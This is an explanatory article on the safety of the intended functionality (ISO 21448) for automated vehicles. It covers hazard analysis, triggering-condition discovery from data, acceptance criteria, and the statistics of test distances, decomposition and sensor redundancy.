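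Analysts using STPA have to identify the hazards themselves. Graubohm and colleagues consider the list of hazardous behaviours especially critical because if the team forgets one, the analysis will also lack every command, scenario and condition that would have followed from it. Their 18 conditions were also coarse, with "rainfall" and "wet road" where the standard suggests separating rain, sleet, hail, fog and several kinds of snow.

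Graubohm and colleagues note that the standard's own STPA example lists "causal factors" without specifying which are triggering conditions and which are insufficiencies. In Adee's summary of the example, a highway pilot gives no brake command before a collision because it wrongly classifies the road as clear. Possible causes include a blocked sensor and a message delayed by a busy data network in the car. Adee labels both as triggering conditions, but a busy data network is hardly a condition of the traffic scenario.

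Zhu and colleagues criticised STPA in 2022 for giving so little guidance that it ends in haphazard brainstorming. Graubohm and colleagues reply that it directs the search at specific commands and so depends less on what individual experts happen to think of. But they leave open how to check that an STPA was thorough, and whether the method would scale from one hazard to a whole vehicle. Its use is spreading nonetheless, and *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) includes research that applied STPA to lane-keeping assistance.

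### Searching recorded data for missing conditions

STPA does not indicate how strongly a condition affects a detector. Other traditional methods are poorly suited to conditions that interact. Failure mode and effects analysis examines one failure at a time, and cause tree analysis assumes that basic causes are independent, whereas bad weather changes the light and the road surface together.

Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, developed a method at Bosch that combines expert judgement with recorded data. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is a variable and each arrow runs from an influence to the variable it affects. Every node has a table of probabilities that depend only on the nodes pointing to it, its parents. The probability of a complete set of values is the product of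 the table entries:

Pr(X₁, …, Xₙ) = Π Pr(Xᵢ | parents of Xᵢ)

The team built a network of seven variables from what two experts knew about the weaknesses of lidar. The detector could miss a vehicle because of occlusion, truncation (part of the vehicle lying outside the sensor's view) or reflections. Reflections depended on road condition and illumination, which both depended on the weather. The team filled in the network's probability tables by counting training examples. If 1,000 examples had the same occlusion, truncation and reflection, and the detector missed 80 of them, the entry for a miss would be 8 percent.

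The team then looks for scenes that do not fit the network. For each vehicle in the test data, the network gives the probability of the actual outcome, a detection or a miss. The p-value is roughly the share of training examples whose outcomes were no more probable than this one. A miss in plain view gets a low p-value because the listed conditions do not explain it. The method flags a scene if more than 5 percent of its vehicles have p-values below 5 percent. Experts inspect the flagged scenes and suggest what the network is missing. The team adds the suggestion to the network, fills in the tables again and counts how many scenes are still flagged.

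The data came from a car with four lidars on the corners of its roof and a neural network as the detector. The description of the dataset is inconsistent, giving about 20,000 instances but also 199,645 data points from highways and 863 from urban roads. The researchers used 80 percent of the data for training and 20 percent for testing, in several random splits.

On average, the method flagged 3.68 percent of the test scenes, few enough for people to examine. Among the scenes flagged for unexplained misses, the experts suggested a new condition in 33 and found none in 29. Traffic density and vehicle dimensions came up most often, 20 times each. Other suggestions included road construction and cars loaded on a trailer. Eight times, the experts pointed to an error in the labels rather than a condition on the road. The team tested the suggestions it had labels for, and also tried removing truncation.

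| Change to the network | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density affects misses | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects occlusion | −49.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects reflection | +7.8% | Rejected |
| Highway or urban setting affects misses | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
| Vehicle activity, such as parked or moving, affects misses | +29.0% | Rejected |
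| Truncation no longer affects misses | +0.5% | Inconclusive |

These percentages measure how well the network explains the recordings, not how many fewer vehicles the lidar would miss. The team tested traffic density on the same dataset that had suggested it, so a separate set of recordings would make the finding stronger. Under the standard, traffic density is still only a potential triggering condition, because nobody has shown that the extra misses make the car behave hazardously. But the experts had left it out of their original network and found it only through the recordings, so the method is useful for correcting an expert list. It can test only conditions that someone has labelled, which is why cars on trailers remained untested.

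### Correlation and cause

Finding a condition does not yet tell an engineer what to change. Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, show how a correlation can suggest the wrong repair. In their invented example, the weather is sunny 60 percent of the time, rainy 30 percent and snowy 10 percent. A camera misses 4 percent of very bright objects in sun, 8 percent in rain and 10.5 percent in snow. Bright objects are mostly seen in sunny weather, which is easier for the detector anyway. The miss rate among objects observed to be bright is

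P(miss | bright) = Σ P(weather | bright) · P(miss | bright, weather) ≈ 4.8%

This is better than the overall rate of 5.5 percent, so brightness appears to help. Making every object bright would not change the weather, however, so the effect of doing that uses the ordinary weather frequencies:

P(miss | do(bright)) = Σ P(weather) · P(miss | bright, weather) ≈ 5.9%

Brightness by itself makes detection worse. Brightening the images on the basis of the correlation would raise the overall miss rate from 5.5 to 5.66 percent, while shifting them towards medium brightness would lower it to 5.39 percent.

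Engineers can use the same reasoning to find the part that needs repair. In a second invented example, with two sensors, heavy traffic makes a miss by the combined system 9.6 times as likely as light traffic does. Heavy traffic affects one sensor by hiding objects and the other directly. The direct route accounts for 82 percent of the effect and the hidden objects for 2 percent, so better recognition of half-hidden cars would achieve little. Gansch and colleagues have not yet tried the approach on a real system. The approach also requires a correct diagram of causes, which experts still have to draw.

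*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes AI agents that write unusual scenarios as structured files, which run in the game engine Unity. Each file records a triggering condition, such as occlusion, clutter or a narrow passage, so that it can be reproduced. The framework represents scenes by the layout of objects instead of a detailed image, so it suits these conditions better than it suits glare from a low sun.

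### Known to whom?

The four areas depend on what is "known", and specialists disagree about whose knowledge counts. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) uses engineers' knowledge, treating a scenario as known if someone has observed it, stored it in a database or designed it from expert knowledge. Madala calls this a misunderstanding. In his view, the aim is to reduce what the vehicle does not know, and an engineer's knowledge does not automatically reach the vehicle. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) comes close to his view, giving inputs outside the training distribution as an example of what is unsafe and unknown.

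For a learned detector, the choice of reading changes what counts as progress. Suppose every engineer on the highway assistant knows about low sun, but the training images contain none. If "known" means known to the engineers, low sun is a known hazard in area 2, and the team should test it under Clause 10. If it means known to the vehicle, low sun stays in area 3 even after the team lists it, until the detector has learned to handle images with low sun or the system can at least recognise that it cannot handle them.

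The Bosch recordings, conversely, contained cars on trailers before the experts had listed them as a possible triggering condition. Training on such recordings would have exposed a detector to the scene even though its engineers had not thought of it. Whether a scenario appears in the training data also does not determine whether it is hazardous, since a network can handle a new kind of image correctly and still make errors on a familiar one.

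ISO does not say whose knowledge it means, but its definitions describe an insufficiency as known or unknown "at a given point in the system lifecycle". That wording fits a development team's records better than the contents of a network. The engineers' reading also makes the clauses workable, because a team must be able to list known scenarios before it can plan tests for them. The reading becomes misleading when a team treats a listed scenario as solved. Madala's warning is therefore best used as a second check, in which the team asks whether the training data contain each known condition and how the detector performs in it. He notes that an overall accuracy of 95 percent can hide much worse results for some groups of pedestrians.

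Whether a scenario is known also depends on how specifically it is described. A team may know that cars cut in but not know the combination of speed and distance at which its system fails to brake. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* describes programs that start from a known type of scenario and search for its most dangerous version.

### Completeness and rates

Analysis is good at exposing causes and missing requirements, such as an unstated rule about pedestrians on highways, but it cannot establish that the list of triggering conditions is complete. Adee observes that the standard offers many methods but no argument that together they find every condition. In Adee's example, Volvo's self-driving cars had a system for detecting large animals, but it could not detect kangaroos in Australia because of the way they move. An analyst could have listed "large animals" as a condition, found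 a function that dealt with them and looked no further.

Yang and colleagues, from the Chinese carmaker FAW and the consultancy Omnex, are more hopeful. They derive scenarios from how a car's controllers interact with each other and their surroundings, instead of collecting them one by one, and argue that this makes completeness "no longer theoretically impossible". Their results do not yet support a claim that strong. They found 13 hazards and 24 control flows for a Level 3 highway pilot, but the control-flow count omits the controller that chooses manoeuvres, which they consider the most critical. They also left the model of the driving environment to a later paper. Even a complete set of controllers and commands would not identify every object that a camera system might miss or misidentify.

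Analysis also cannot supply rates by itself. STPA produces no probabilities, and the probabilities in a Bayesian network hold only for conditions like those in the recordings. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, examined how much data is needed to estimate a rate. They used lidar detectors that discard uncertain detections, and set the cut-off to keep the average share of wrong detections among those accepted in each frame within a small limit. They then asked whether a cut-off chosen at close range or in clear weather still met the limit at long range or in rain.

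KITTI and nuScenes, two public datasets, have too few independent recordings to test any of Patel and Jung's target limits. Successive frames show nearly the same scene, so only separate recordings count as independent evidence. By their formula, a limit of 1 percent requires about 300 independent recordings in a given condition to choose the cut-off and nearly 370 more to test it, even if every accepted detection is correct. The part of nuScenes they used has only 24 daytime recordings in rain.

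## Evidence from statistics: turning acceptable risk into a test distance

Test driving can supply rates that analysis cannot, provided the team first decides what rate it will accept. Under Clause 6 of ISO 21448, the team sets this rate as an acceptance criterion, such as at most one accident per million kilometres. Under Clause 9, it sets a validation target, a test result from which it could argue that the system meets the criterion, such as three million kilometres without false braking.

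An acceptance criterion does not have to be a rate. ISO gives the example of a lane-keeping assistant that steers when it should not. The team can compare the resulting sideways movement with the movement caused by a gust of wind, which drivers can control, and limit the assistant's steering authority accordingly. Putze and colleagues found that Clauses 6, 7 and 9 allow a team to evaluate every risk qualitatively, although the standard strongly promotes quantitative criteria in its examples. But a team that chooses a limit on the probability of harm has to estimate that probability. One criterion may need several validation targets, which depend on the market where the car will be sold.

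### Principles for accepting risk

The standard lists four principles from which a team can derive a criterion.

| Principle | When the risk is acceptable | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | Reducing it further would take effort out of proportion to the benefit | The further measures that are feasible, and their cost |
| Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) | The new technology does not noticeably raise the death rate of the age group with the lowest one | The death rate of that group |
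| At least as good overall (GAMAB, from the French) | The new system as a whole is no more dangerous than a comparable one already in use | The accident rate or acceptance criterion of the existing system |
| Positive risk balance (PRB) | The system prevents more harm than it causes | The harm that occurs with human drivers |

*State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) reports that GAMAB and MEM are widely used in other sectors and that interest in positive risk balance for automated driving is growing. It connects this interest with a German ethics commission's 2017 recommendations. A team may use a different principle, but Betschinske and colleagues know of only one alternative, "Effectively No Fleet Incidents".

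Abbaspour and colleagues write that these principles ensure a risk no greater than that of a competent human driver or the existing system, but ALARP and MEM do not ensure this. Under ALARP, a risk can remain high even after a developer has taken every practicable measure, and MEM makes no comparison with driving.

Each principle requires a benchmark, and the choice of benchmark can matter more than the statistics that follow. A benchmark of "human drivers" may include drunk drivers and people in old cars without modern safety equipment, or only sober drivers in new cars. The second group has fewer accidents, so a system has to be safer to match it.

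The standard also does not accept a low average by itself. Clause 7 requires the team to show that no known scenario could lead to an unreasonable risk for specific road users, so good results on highways cannot make up for a known danger to cyclists. Simon Burton, a safety director at Bosch, says developers need a structured argument that the car follows safe driving principles in all foreseeable circumstances, as far as is reasonably practicable. A measured rate can be part of that argument.

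### A benchmark for false braking

Annex C of the standard gives a worked example of false emergency braking, which Betschinske and colleagues reconstruct. An emergency braking system exists to prevent rear-end collisions caused by people, so the example requires that false braking be no more likely than those collisions. The standard does not name the principle behind this requirement, but Betschinske and colleagues interpret it as a positive risk balance.

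The benchmark B is the average distance that human drivers cover between rear-end collisions:

B = M / A

M is the distance that all vehicles travel in a year, and A is the number of rear-end collisions they have in that time. In an imaginary country where vehicles travel 500 billion km a year and have 500,000 rear-end collisions, B = M/A is one million km. Both statistics are uncertain, so the example uses the highest plausible M and the lowest plausible A. This assumes the best human driving record that the data allow, which makes the benchmark as strict as possible.

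The team can then adjust the benchmark with two factors. The first is a safety factor, which the standard requires to be at least one. A factor of one leaves the benchmark unchanged, and a higher factor makes it stricter. With a factor of two, the system in the imaginary country may brake falsely only once in two million km. The second factor, which is below one, corrects for collisions in which the driver in front had a good reason to brake.

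The comparison is strict in treating every false braking as if it caused a collision, although often nobody is close behind. A team can allow for this by estimating how often false braking leads to harm, which also shortens the test. The comparison is also lenient, because it assumes that the system could prevent every rear-end collision, which no emergency brake does. Betschinske and colleagues suggest a further factor to correct for that.

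### Deriving the event-free distance

The benchmark gives the accepted rate of harm, A_H, which in the example is one event per million km. Driving a million km and checking that at most one event occurs is too weak a test, because a system that brakes falsely twice as often as allowed would still have a 41 percent chance of passing.

The standard's example therefore uses the Poisson distribution, which describes how many events occur over a given distance if they happen independently and at a constant average rate. Suppose that a system brakes falsely at exactly the accepted rate. Over a test distance τ, the average number of events is

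λ = A_H · τ

If we divide the distance into n short stretches, each has a probability λ/n of a false braking. The probability of no false braking over the whole distance is then (1 − λ/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−λ) as the stretches become shorter. A system that brakes falsely more often than allowed has a smaller chance of completing the distance without a false braking.

The team chooses α, the chance it will accept of passing a system that is too dangerous. Setting e^(−A_H · τ) equal to α and solving for the distance gives

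τ = −ln(α) / A_H

For α = 0.05, usually called 95 percent confidence, −ln(α) is about 3.0, so the system must drive 3.0 million km without a false braking. This is the source of the common rule of thumb that an event-free test must be three times as long as the distance between events it is meant to demonstrate.

ISO 21448 uses α for the confidence level itself, so it writes the numerator as −ln(1 − α). For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 in the formula above and 0.95 in the standard's version, and both give the same distance. Entering 0.95 in the formula above by mistake would give a test distance of only 51,000 km.

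The standard does not prescribe a confidence level, and the choice has a large effect:

- 63 percent requires 1.0 million km;
- 90 percent requires 2.3 million km;
- 95 percent requires 3.0 million km;
- 99 percent requires 4.6 million km.

Betschinske and colleagues report that the standard's example uses a confidence level of 67 percent and that 99 percent would require 4.6 times the distance. That factor fits a confidence level of 63 percent, which results from driving the benchmark distance once without an event. At 63 percent confidence, a system exactly at the limit of acceptable risk has a 37 percent chance of passing.

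A 95 percent confidence level means that a system exactly at the risk limit would fail the test 95 percent of the time. It is not the probability that a system that passes is safe enough, which also depends on how safe the candidates were to begin with. Suppose that 100 systems take the test, of which 90 are slightly too dangerous and ten are twice as safe as required. On average, between four and five of the dangerous systems pass, but only about two of the safe ones do. Most of the systems that pass are therefore too dangerous, even though the test worked as designed.

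### How good systems fail

Only two of the ten safe systems pass in this example because a system twice as safe as required still brakes falsely once every two million km. It has only a 22 percent chance of completing a 3.0 million km test without a false braking. The chance of passing for a system s times as safe as required is α^(1/s), which is still only 74 percent when s is ten.

A team can improve these odds by allowing some events and driving further. To allow k events, it chooses a distance for which the probability of k or fewer events, at the accepted rate, is no more than α:

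P(X ≤ k) = Σ e^(−λ) · λⁱ / i! ≤ α, with i running from 0 to k

| False brakings allowed | Test distance | Chance of passing if twice as safe as required | Chance of passing if ten times as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million km | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4.7 million km | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6.3 million km | 39% | 97% |
| 5 | 10.5 million km | 57% | over 99% |

In every row, a system at the limit has a 5 percent chance of passing. The event-free test is the shortest, so it appeals to a team with a fixed budget, but it makes sense only for a system far better than the criterion. A team that expects its system to be only twice as good as required has to allow four events and drive about 9.2 million km for a slightly better than even chance of passing.

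The team must choose the number of allowed events before the test begins. Suppose it plans an event-free test, sees one false braking and decides to continue to 4.7 million km under the one-event rule. A system at the limit then has two ways to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5 to 7.6 percent. Further extensions would raise it again. Betschinske and colleagues therefore rule out extending a test of this type. After a failure, the team must start a new test from zero and, depending on how severe the event was, may first have to modify the system.

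Restarting the test after a modification has a similar weakness if the modification does not help. A system that stays at the limit through five separate attempts has a 23 percent chance of passing at least one of them. The evidence therefore includes a record of each failed attempt and what the engineers changed after it.

### The same sum for fatal crashes

A test of three million kilometres is expensive but possible, and carmakers have long relied on such tests for systems up to Level 2. But an engineer at Zenseact, a driving software company, told Autonomous Vehicle International that the "million miles problem" also affects driver assistance, because emergency braking and steering can themselves cause harm.

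At Level 4, no driver is there to catch the system's errors, so the natural benchmark includes the worst outcome. American statistics provide one. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) counted 36,297 fatal crashes in 2024, according to a summary by the National Safety Council, or NSC. The monthly traffic volumes in NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) add up to about 3,294 billion miles for 2024. The benchmark is therefore

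B = 3,294 billion / 36,297 ≈ 91 million miles

and the event-free distance at 95 percent confidence is 3.0 times as long, or about 272 million miles (438 million km). A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need more than 12 years. Even then, they would have shown only that the system is no worse than the average human driver.

The required test distance is considerably shorter if it is based on drivers involved in fatal crashes rather than on the crashes themselves. A fatal crash between two cars counts once in the national statistics but would appear in the records of both cars. A test fleet counts every fatal crash involving one of its cars, so the matching human figure is the number of drivers involved, which was 55,620 in 2024. This gives one involvement per 59 million miles and a test of about 177 million miles, which is still far beyond an ordinary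 test programme.

The benchmark also varies with time and place. NHTSA reports 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024 and estimates 1.10 for 2025. Its *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) gives a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026. State figures for 2025 range from 0.47 in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico. If each death counts as a separate event, the event-free distance is 188 million miles at New Mexico's rate and 637 million at Rhode Island's. As human driving becomes safer, an automated system has to drive further to show that it is as safe.

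Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published the best-known early version of this calculation in 2016. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports their figures. Using the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, Kalra and Paddock found that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

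Showing that a system is safer than human drivers takes a much longer test if the improvement is small. For a system that is 20 percent safer, Kalra and Paddock calculated a distance of about five billion miles, with about 43 deaths expected over that distance. Using the fatal crash rate for 2024 gives 4.9 billion miles, which would take the fleet of a hundred cars more than 220 years. The distance is so long because similar rates produce similar numbers of events, and only a very large count can distinguish them. Even over this distance, a system that really is 20 percent safer would pass the test only about half the time.

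Stricter requirements make the test distance even longer. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test* (2021) considers how safe perception alone would have to be. Because perception is only one source of fatal crashes, and society may expect a machine to be safer than a person, the paper sets the accepted rate of fatal crashes caused by perception at between one twentieth and one thousandth of the human rate. It also considers α as low as 0.01 percent, which raises the multiplier from 3.0 to 9.2. Applied to the 2024 fatal crash rate, these values give test distances between 5.4 billion and 836 billion miles.

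Specialists now largely take this conclusion for granted. Putze and colleagues call it well known that distance alone cannot establish an upper limit on the probability of harm for automated driving. Betschinske and colleagues agree that a target derived as for Level 2 would not be feasible at higher levels. They quote a draft of ISO/TS 5083, the specification for automated driving systems, which suggested about as much real-world driving for Level 3 as for the best current Level 2 systems. Driving that far may reveal unexpected problems, but it cannot establish a fatal crash rate, so the safety argument has to rely more on other evidence.

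The required test distance limits what a company can prove before release. A large commercial fleet can eventually cover hundreds of millions of miles in service, and its crash record then becomes evidence in its own right, but by then the public has already been exposed to the risk.

### What the formula assumes

The derivation assumes that events are independent and occur at a constant rate, that the routes are representative, and that the software does not change. Zhao and colleagues consider this kind of model an acceptable approximation in many practical cases, but acknowledge that its assumptions may not hold.

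Independence is doubtful for a system whose errors have triggering conditions. Suppose a detector mistakes a new bridge for an obstacle when the sun is low. A test car that uses the road every evening may brake there five times in one week and not again for months. If all false brakings came in groups of five, a system with the accepted average rate would have one group every five million km. Its chance of completing 3.0 million km without an event would be 55 percent instead of 5 percent. An event-free test would then be weak evidence about the average rate. A team could reduce the problem by spreading the driving over many roads, seasons and cars.

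The rate is unlikely to be constant on any individual road, since rain, darkness and heavy traffic all change it. The test still gives the correct average if it contains these conditions in the same proportions as ordinary use. Consider a system that brakes falsely only in snow and whose average rate is exactly at the acceptable limit. It passes 22 percent of the time if the test includes half as much snow as customers will meet, and always passes if the test takes place in summer. ISO therefore requires the chosen methods to cover the relevant scenarios sufficiently, and Betschinske and colleagues add that a team must justify its routes. The team can justify them only for conditions it knows to be relevant, so the statistics still depend on the earlier analysis.

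The test also requires someone to recognise each event. Deciding whether a braking was false is harder than recording a crash, since a cautious driver might have braked in the same situation. If the reviewers miss half of the false brakings, this has the same effect on the result as halving the distance driven.

### What a software update does to the evidence

A fleet of 20 test cars, each driving 500 km a day, takes 300 days to cover 3.0 million km. The formula applies to one version of the system, so the software would have to stay the same throughout. If the team installs an update after 290 days, the kilometres already driven apply only to the old version, and in the strict form of the test the count returns to zero.

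Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small changes in a system's architecture or functions can shift its behaviour significantly. For example, retraining a detector to improve it on snowy roads can introduce new errors elsewhere. Test kilometres driven with the old version are useful only if the team has a reason to believe the new version is no worse.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how strong that belief has to be. They used a form of Bayesian statistics in which assessors state their beliefs before the test and update them with the results. Assessors can rarely justify a complete set of beliefs, so the method uses the few they can defend and assumes the most pessimistic case consistent with them.

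In their example, the assessors begin with 90 percent confidence that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, perhaps because a simple and thoroughly checked safety monitor supervises its learned parts. After 69 million miles without a death, they can claim with 95 percent confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. Kalra and Paddock's method requires 275 million miles for the same claim. If the assessors began with only 10 percent confidence, they would need 476 million.

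The company then replaces version A, which has completed its 69 million miles, with version B. How much further B must drive without a death depends on how sure the assessors are that B is no worse than A.

| Confidence that version B is no worse than A | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

With a doubt of 1 percent, version B thus needs more than a quarter of the distance that A needed. With a doubt of 20 percent, it needs more than twice that distance, despite A's clean record. This is because the assessors started with a strong belief about A's safety but believe only that B is probably no worse than A, and the method assigns the remaining 20 percent to the worst case. If they could defend the same initial belief about B as they had about A, they could assess B from scratch and would need only 69 million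 miles.

These figures depend on the chosen beliefs and on a deliberately pessimistic method, so they are not a general estimate of how much testing an update needs. They show why a company needs separate evidence about what each update changed, such as repeated tests on recorded data or a safety monitor that stays the same when the learned parts change. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such a monitor could justify treating the rate of the whole car as constant, but only as a first approximation, because a new detector also changes which errors the monitor has to catch. The same calculation applies when unchanged software moves to a new city, and assessors then have to judge how closely its roads resemble those of the old one.

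## Ways to reduce the test distance and the assumptions they need

Driving 3.0 million km to test one version of one braking system is expensive, so engineers look for ways to reach the same confidence with less driving. Betschinske and colleagues, whose research the supplier Continental funded, assessed ten approaches and found that none could fully replace road testing.

The researchers asked whether a team can calculate how much driving an approach saves, whether its assumptions threaten the validity of the result, whether data or methods are still missing, and how much a tester must know about the system's internals. The answers are their own judgements.

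| Approach | How it could save road driving | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Decompose the acceptance criterion | Count hazardous behaviour instead of harm | The probabilities may depend on each other or on the system |
| Decompose the hazardous behaviour | Count a frequent trigger and test the response separately | Response rates from an earlier system may not apply |
| Use redundancy | Test each channel to a less demanding target | Channels may share errors |
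| Lower the certainty required | Accept less confidence or a smaller safety factor | More unsafe systems pass |
| Test sequentially | Evaluate continuously and carry on after an event | Badly chosen hypotheses remove the guarantee |
| Use Bayesian statistics | Start from earlier knowledge | No accepted method turns that knowledge into numbers |
| Choose high-yield routes | Drive where errors are likely, then correct for the bias | Nobody has worked out the correction for road tests |
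| Analyse extreme values | Extrapolate from near misses | The result depends on how the team measures nearness |
| Repeat road tests virtually | Replay old recordings to a new system | No published method adapts recordings to new sensors |
| Test selected scenarios | Weight each result by how often the scenario occurs | There is no agreed level of coverage |

Only the first approach and sequential testing received no negative rating on any criterion. Even these lack practical guidance and worked examples.

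### Counting the behaviour instead of the harm

The 3.0 million km test treats every false braking as a collision. Annex C of ISO 21448 contains a less strict calculation, which converts the accepted rate of harm, A_H, into an accepted rate of hazardous behaviour, R_HB:

R_HB = A_H / [P(S|C) · P(C|E) · P(E|HB)]

P(E|HB), the exposure, is the probability that a false braking happens where it can do harm, for example with another car close behind. P(C|E) is the probability that the people involved cannot control the situation. P(S|C) is the probability that the outcome is severe enough to count under the criterion.

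Suppose the accepted rate is one collision per million km, and the three probabilities are 0.1 for exposure, 0.5 for lack of control and 1 for severity. One false braking in 20 then leads to a collision, so the acceptable rate of false braking is one per 50,000 km. The event-free test distance needed for 95 percent confidence falls from 3.0 million km to 150,000 km.

An error in any of the probabilities causes a proportional error in the test distance. If exposure is really 0.2, the test should have been 300,000 km long. A system exactly at the true limit would then have a 22 percent chance of completing the shorter test, instead of the intended 5 percent. Betschinske and colleagues note that the formula includes no confidence levels for the three probabilities, and the standard's example takes them as known from field data.

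Putze and colleagues object to that assumption, especially for automated driving. A system that works only in traffic jams almost always has a vehicle in front of it, and one that uses highways more often encounters more trucks. Because exposure depends on where and when the system drives, figures from human drivers or an earlier system may not apply. The same problem can arise with false braking, because if a detector errs mainly in dense traffic, there will more often be a car close behind when the system brakes.

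They also find that the formula omits some conditions. The severity of a collision may depend on how hard the car braked, but P(S|C) makes it depend only on the loss of control. The formula also covers one hazardous behaviour at a time. In their example of the truck carrying plates of ice, the ice can hit the car because the car followed too closely or because it swerved badly. If the team allows each behaviour the full accepted rate, the total harm can be twice what it meant to accept.

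Their repair adds up every known route to the harm H, where each route combines a triggering condition T, a hazardous behaviour B and a hazardous event E:

P(H) ≤ Σ P(T) · P(B|T) · P(E|B,T) · P(H|E,B,T)

The sum is an upper limit because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their probabilities. If the routes overlap heavily, this limit is too conservative. The team can then subtract the overlaps, but it must estimate them too.

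This corrects the formula but makes it harder to use. Each probability needs its own evidence for the system under test, or a reason to accept other data. Putze and colleagues leave the methods of obtaining these probabilities to later research. The limit also holds only if all harm arises in ways the team has identified. It leaves out the unknown hazardous scenarios of area 3, which are a main reason for driving long distances.

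### Separating the trigger from the response

Another method splits the hazardous behaviour itself. A car can fail to brake for an object only if there is an object, so

rate of failures = rate of objects · P(failure | object)

*Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020) illustrated this with a car on a straight road where stationary objects occasionally lie. If traffic data show fewer than one object per 100 km, and perception tests show that the car misses fewer than one object in 1,000, the collision rate is below 0.01 · 0.001 per km, or one per 100,000 km. ISO 21448 adopted the method in its Annex C.

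Each of the two limits has a chance of being wrong, α₁ for the objects and α₂ for the misses. The combined claim can be wrong only if at least one limit is wrong, which has a probability of at most α₁ + α₂. A team that wants 95 percent confidence overall can therefore allow each limit a 2.5 percent chance of being wrong.

The split does not save any driving by itself. To show a miss rate below one in 1,000 with an error probability of 2.5 percent, the car must encounter about 3,700 objects without missing one. At one object per 100 km, that would take 370,000 km on the road, compared with 300,000 km for a direct test of the collision rate. The team saves distance only if it can get the encounters with less driving, for instance by placing objects on a test track. The staged objects must be as hard to detect as the ones on real roads.

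As a car approaches an object, its perception system makes several distance estimates, and the car hits the object only if all of them are too long. Vaicenavicius and colleagues claim only that the chance of a collision is no greater than the smallest of the individual chances of error. If each of five estimates had a 0.1 percent chance of error, this limit would be 0.1 percent. They avoid the further shortcut of multiplying the five chances, which would give one in a quadrillion, because errors in successive images may occur together.

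Betschinske and colleagues have applied the same split to false braking. An emergency braking system may wrongly predict many collisions but brake for few of them, so a team can measure the rate of false predictions over a shorter distance than the rate of false braking. The team still needs to know how often the system brakes after a false prediction. Recordings from an earlier vehicle could supply that figure, but only if the false predictions in the old and new data are alike. If they differ, there is no established way to correct the figure.

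### Redundancy and shared errors

Redundancy could reduce the test distance far more. Suppose a car has two perception channels that each miss one object in 1,000, and it brakes if either channel reports an object. If the misses are independent, both channels miss only one object in a million. The team could then test each channel on about 3,700 objects instead of directly testing the whole system on 3.0 million.

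If the channels share a tenth of their misses, however, they jointly miss about one object in 10,000, which is a hundred times worse. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give the general relation for two channels with the same small miss rate p:

p_system ≈ ρ · p + p²

Here ρ is the correlation between the channels' errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always err together. Unless ρ is about as small as p, the first term dominates and the second channel cuts the miss rate by a factor of only about 1/ρ.

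Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how much data it takes to show that perception is much safer than a human driver. Under their most favourable assumptions, a direct test needs 1.5 trillion labelled images. Using two independent channels would reduce this to 52 million, but a correlation of 0.01 between them raises it to 37 billion. Showing that the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as the direct test, because the team has to measure how rarely both channels fail together, which it was trying to avoid.

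They also measured error correlations between small neural networks. Two networks trained to recognize handwritten letters from the same images had a correlation of 0.71. Using separate training images, different designs and different starting weights reduced it only to 0.58. Networks given views of three-dimensional digits from different angles had a correlation of about 0.25. The tasks were simple, and different viewing angles are a weak substitute for physically different sensors.

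Measurements from real cameras and lidar are now available. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on the same nuScenes scenes and recorded which of 187,544 labelled objects each one found. The last column of the table is the product of the two miss rates, which is the joint miss rate we would expect if the two detectors' errors were independent.

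| Distance to object | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both miss if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% |

The errors are correlated at every distance. The figures correspond to a correlation of 0.40 overall and 0.16 within 10 m. Part of the overall correlation arises because distant objects are hard for both sensors to detect, so a team should at least compare objects at similar distances. If the correlation stayed at 0.16 in a better system, where each channel misses one object in 1,000, both channels would miss the same object about 160 times as often as independent channels would.

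The miss rates don't measure how often a car would fail to brake, because they come from single frames, include distant and half-hidden objects, and count a detection as a miss if it puts the object in the wrong place. Cao and colleagues did not test radar or separate the results by weather and lighting, so their results don't show how much a radar channel would help in fog or glare.

There is good reason to expect some independence between different sensors. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the example of direct sunlight, which blinds a camera while a radar continues to measure distances. It also describes causes that affect several sensors at once. Wrong calibration shifts their data relative to each other even though each sensor appears to work correctly, and a software delay can corrupt the data before the system combines it. ISO 26262 would cover many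 of these causes as faults, but a redundancy argument has to include them whichever standard applies.

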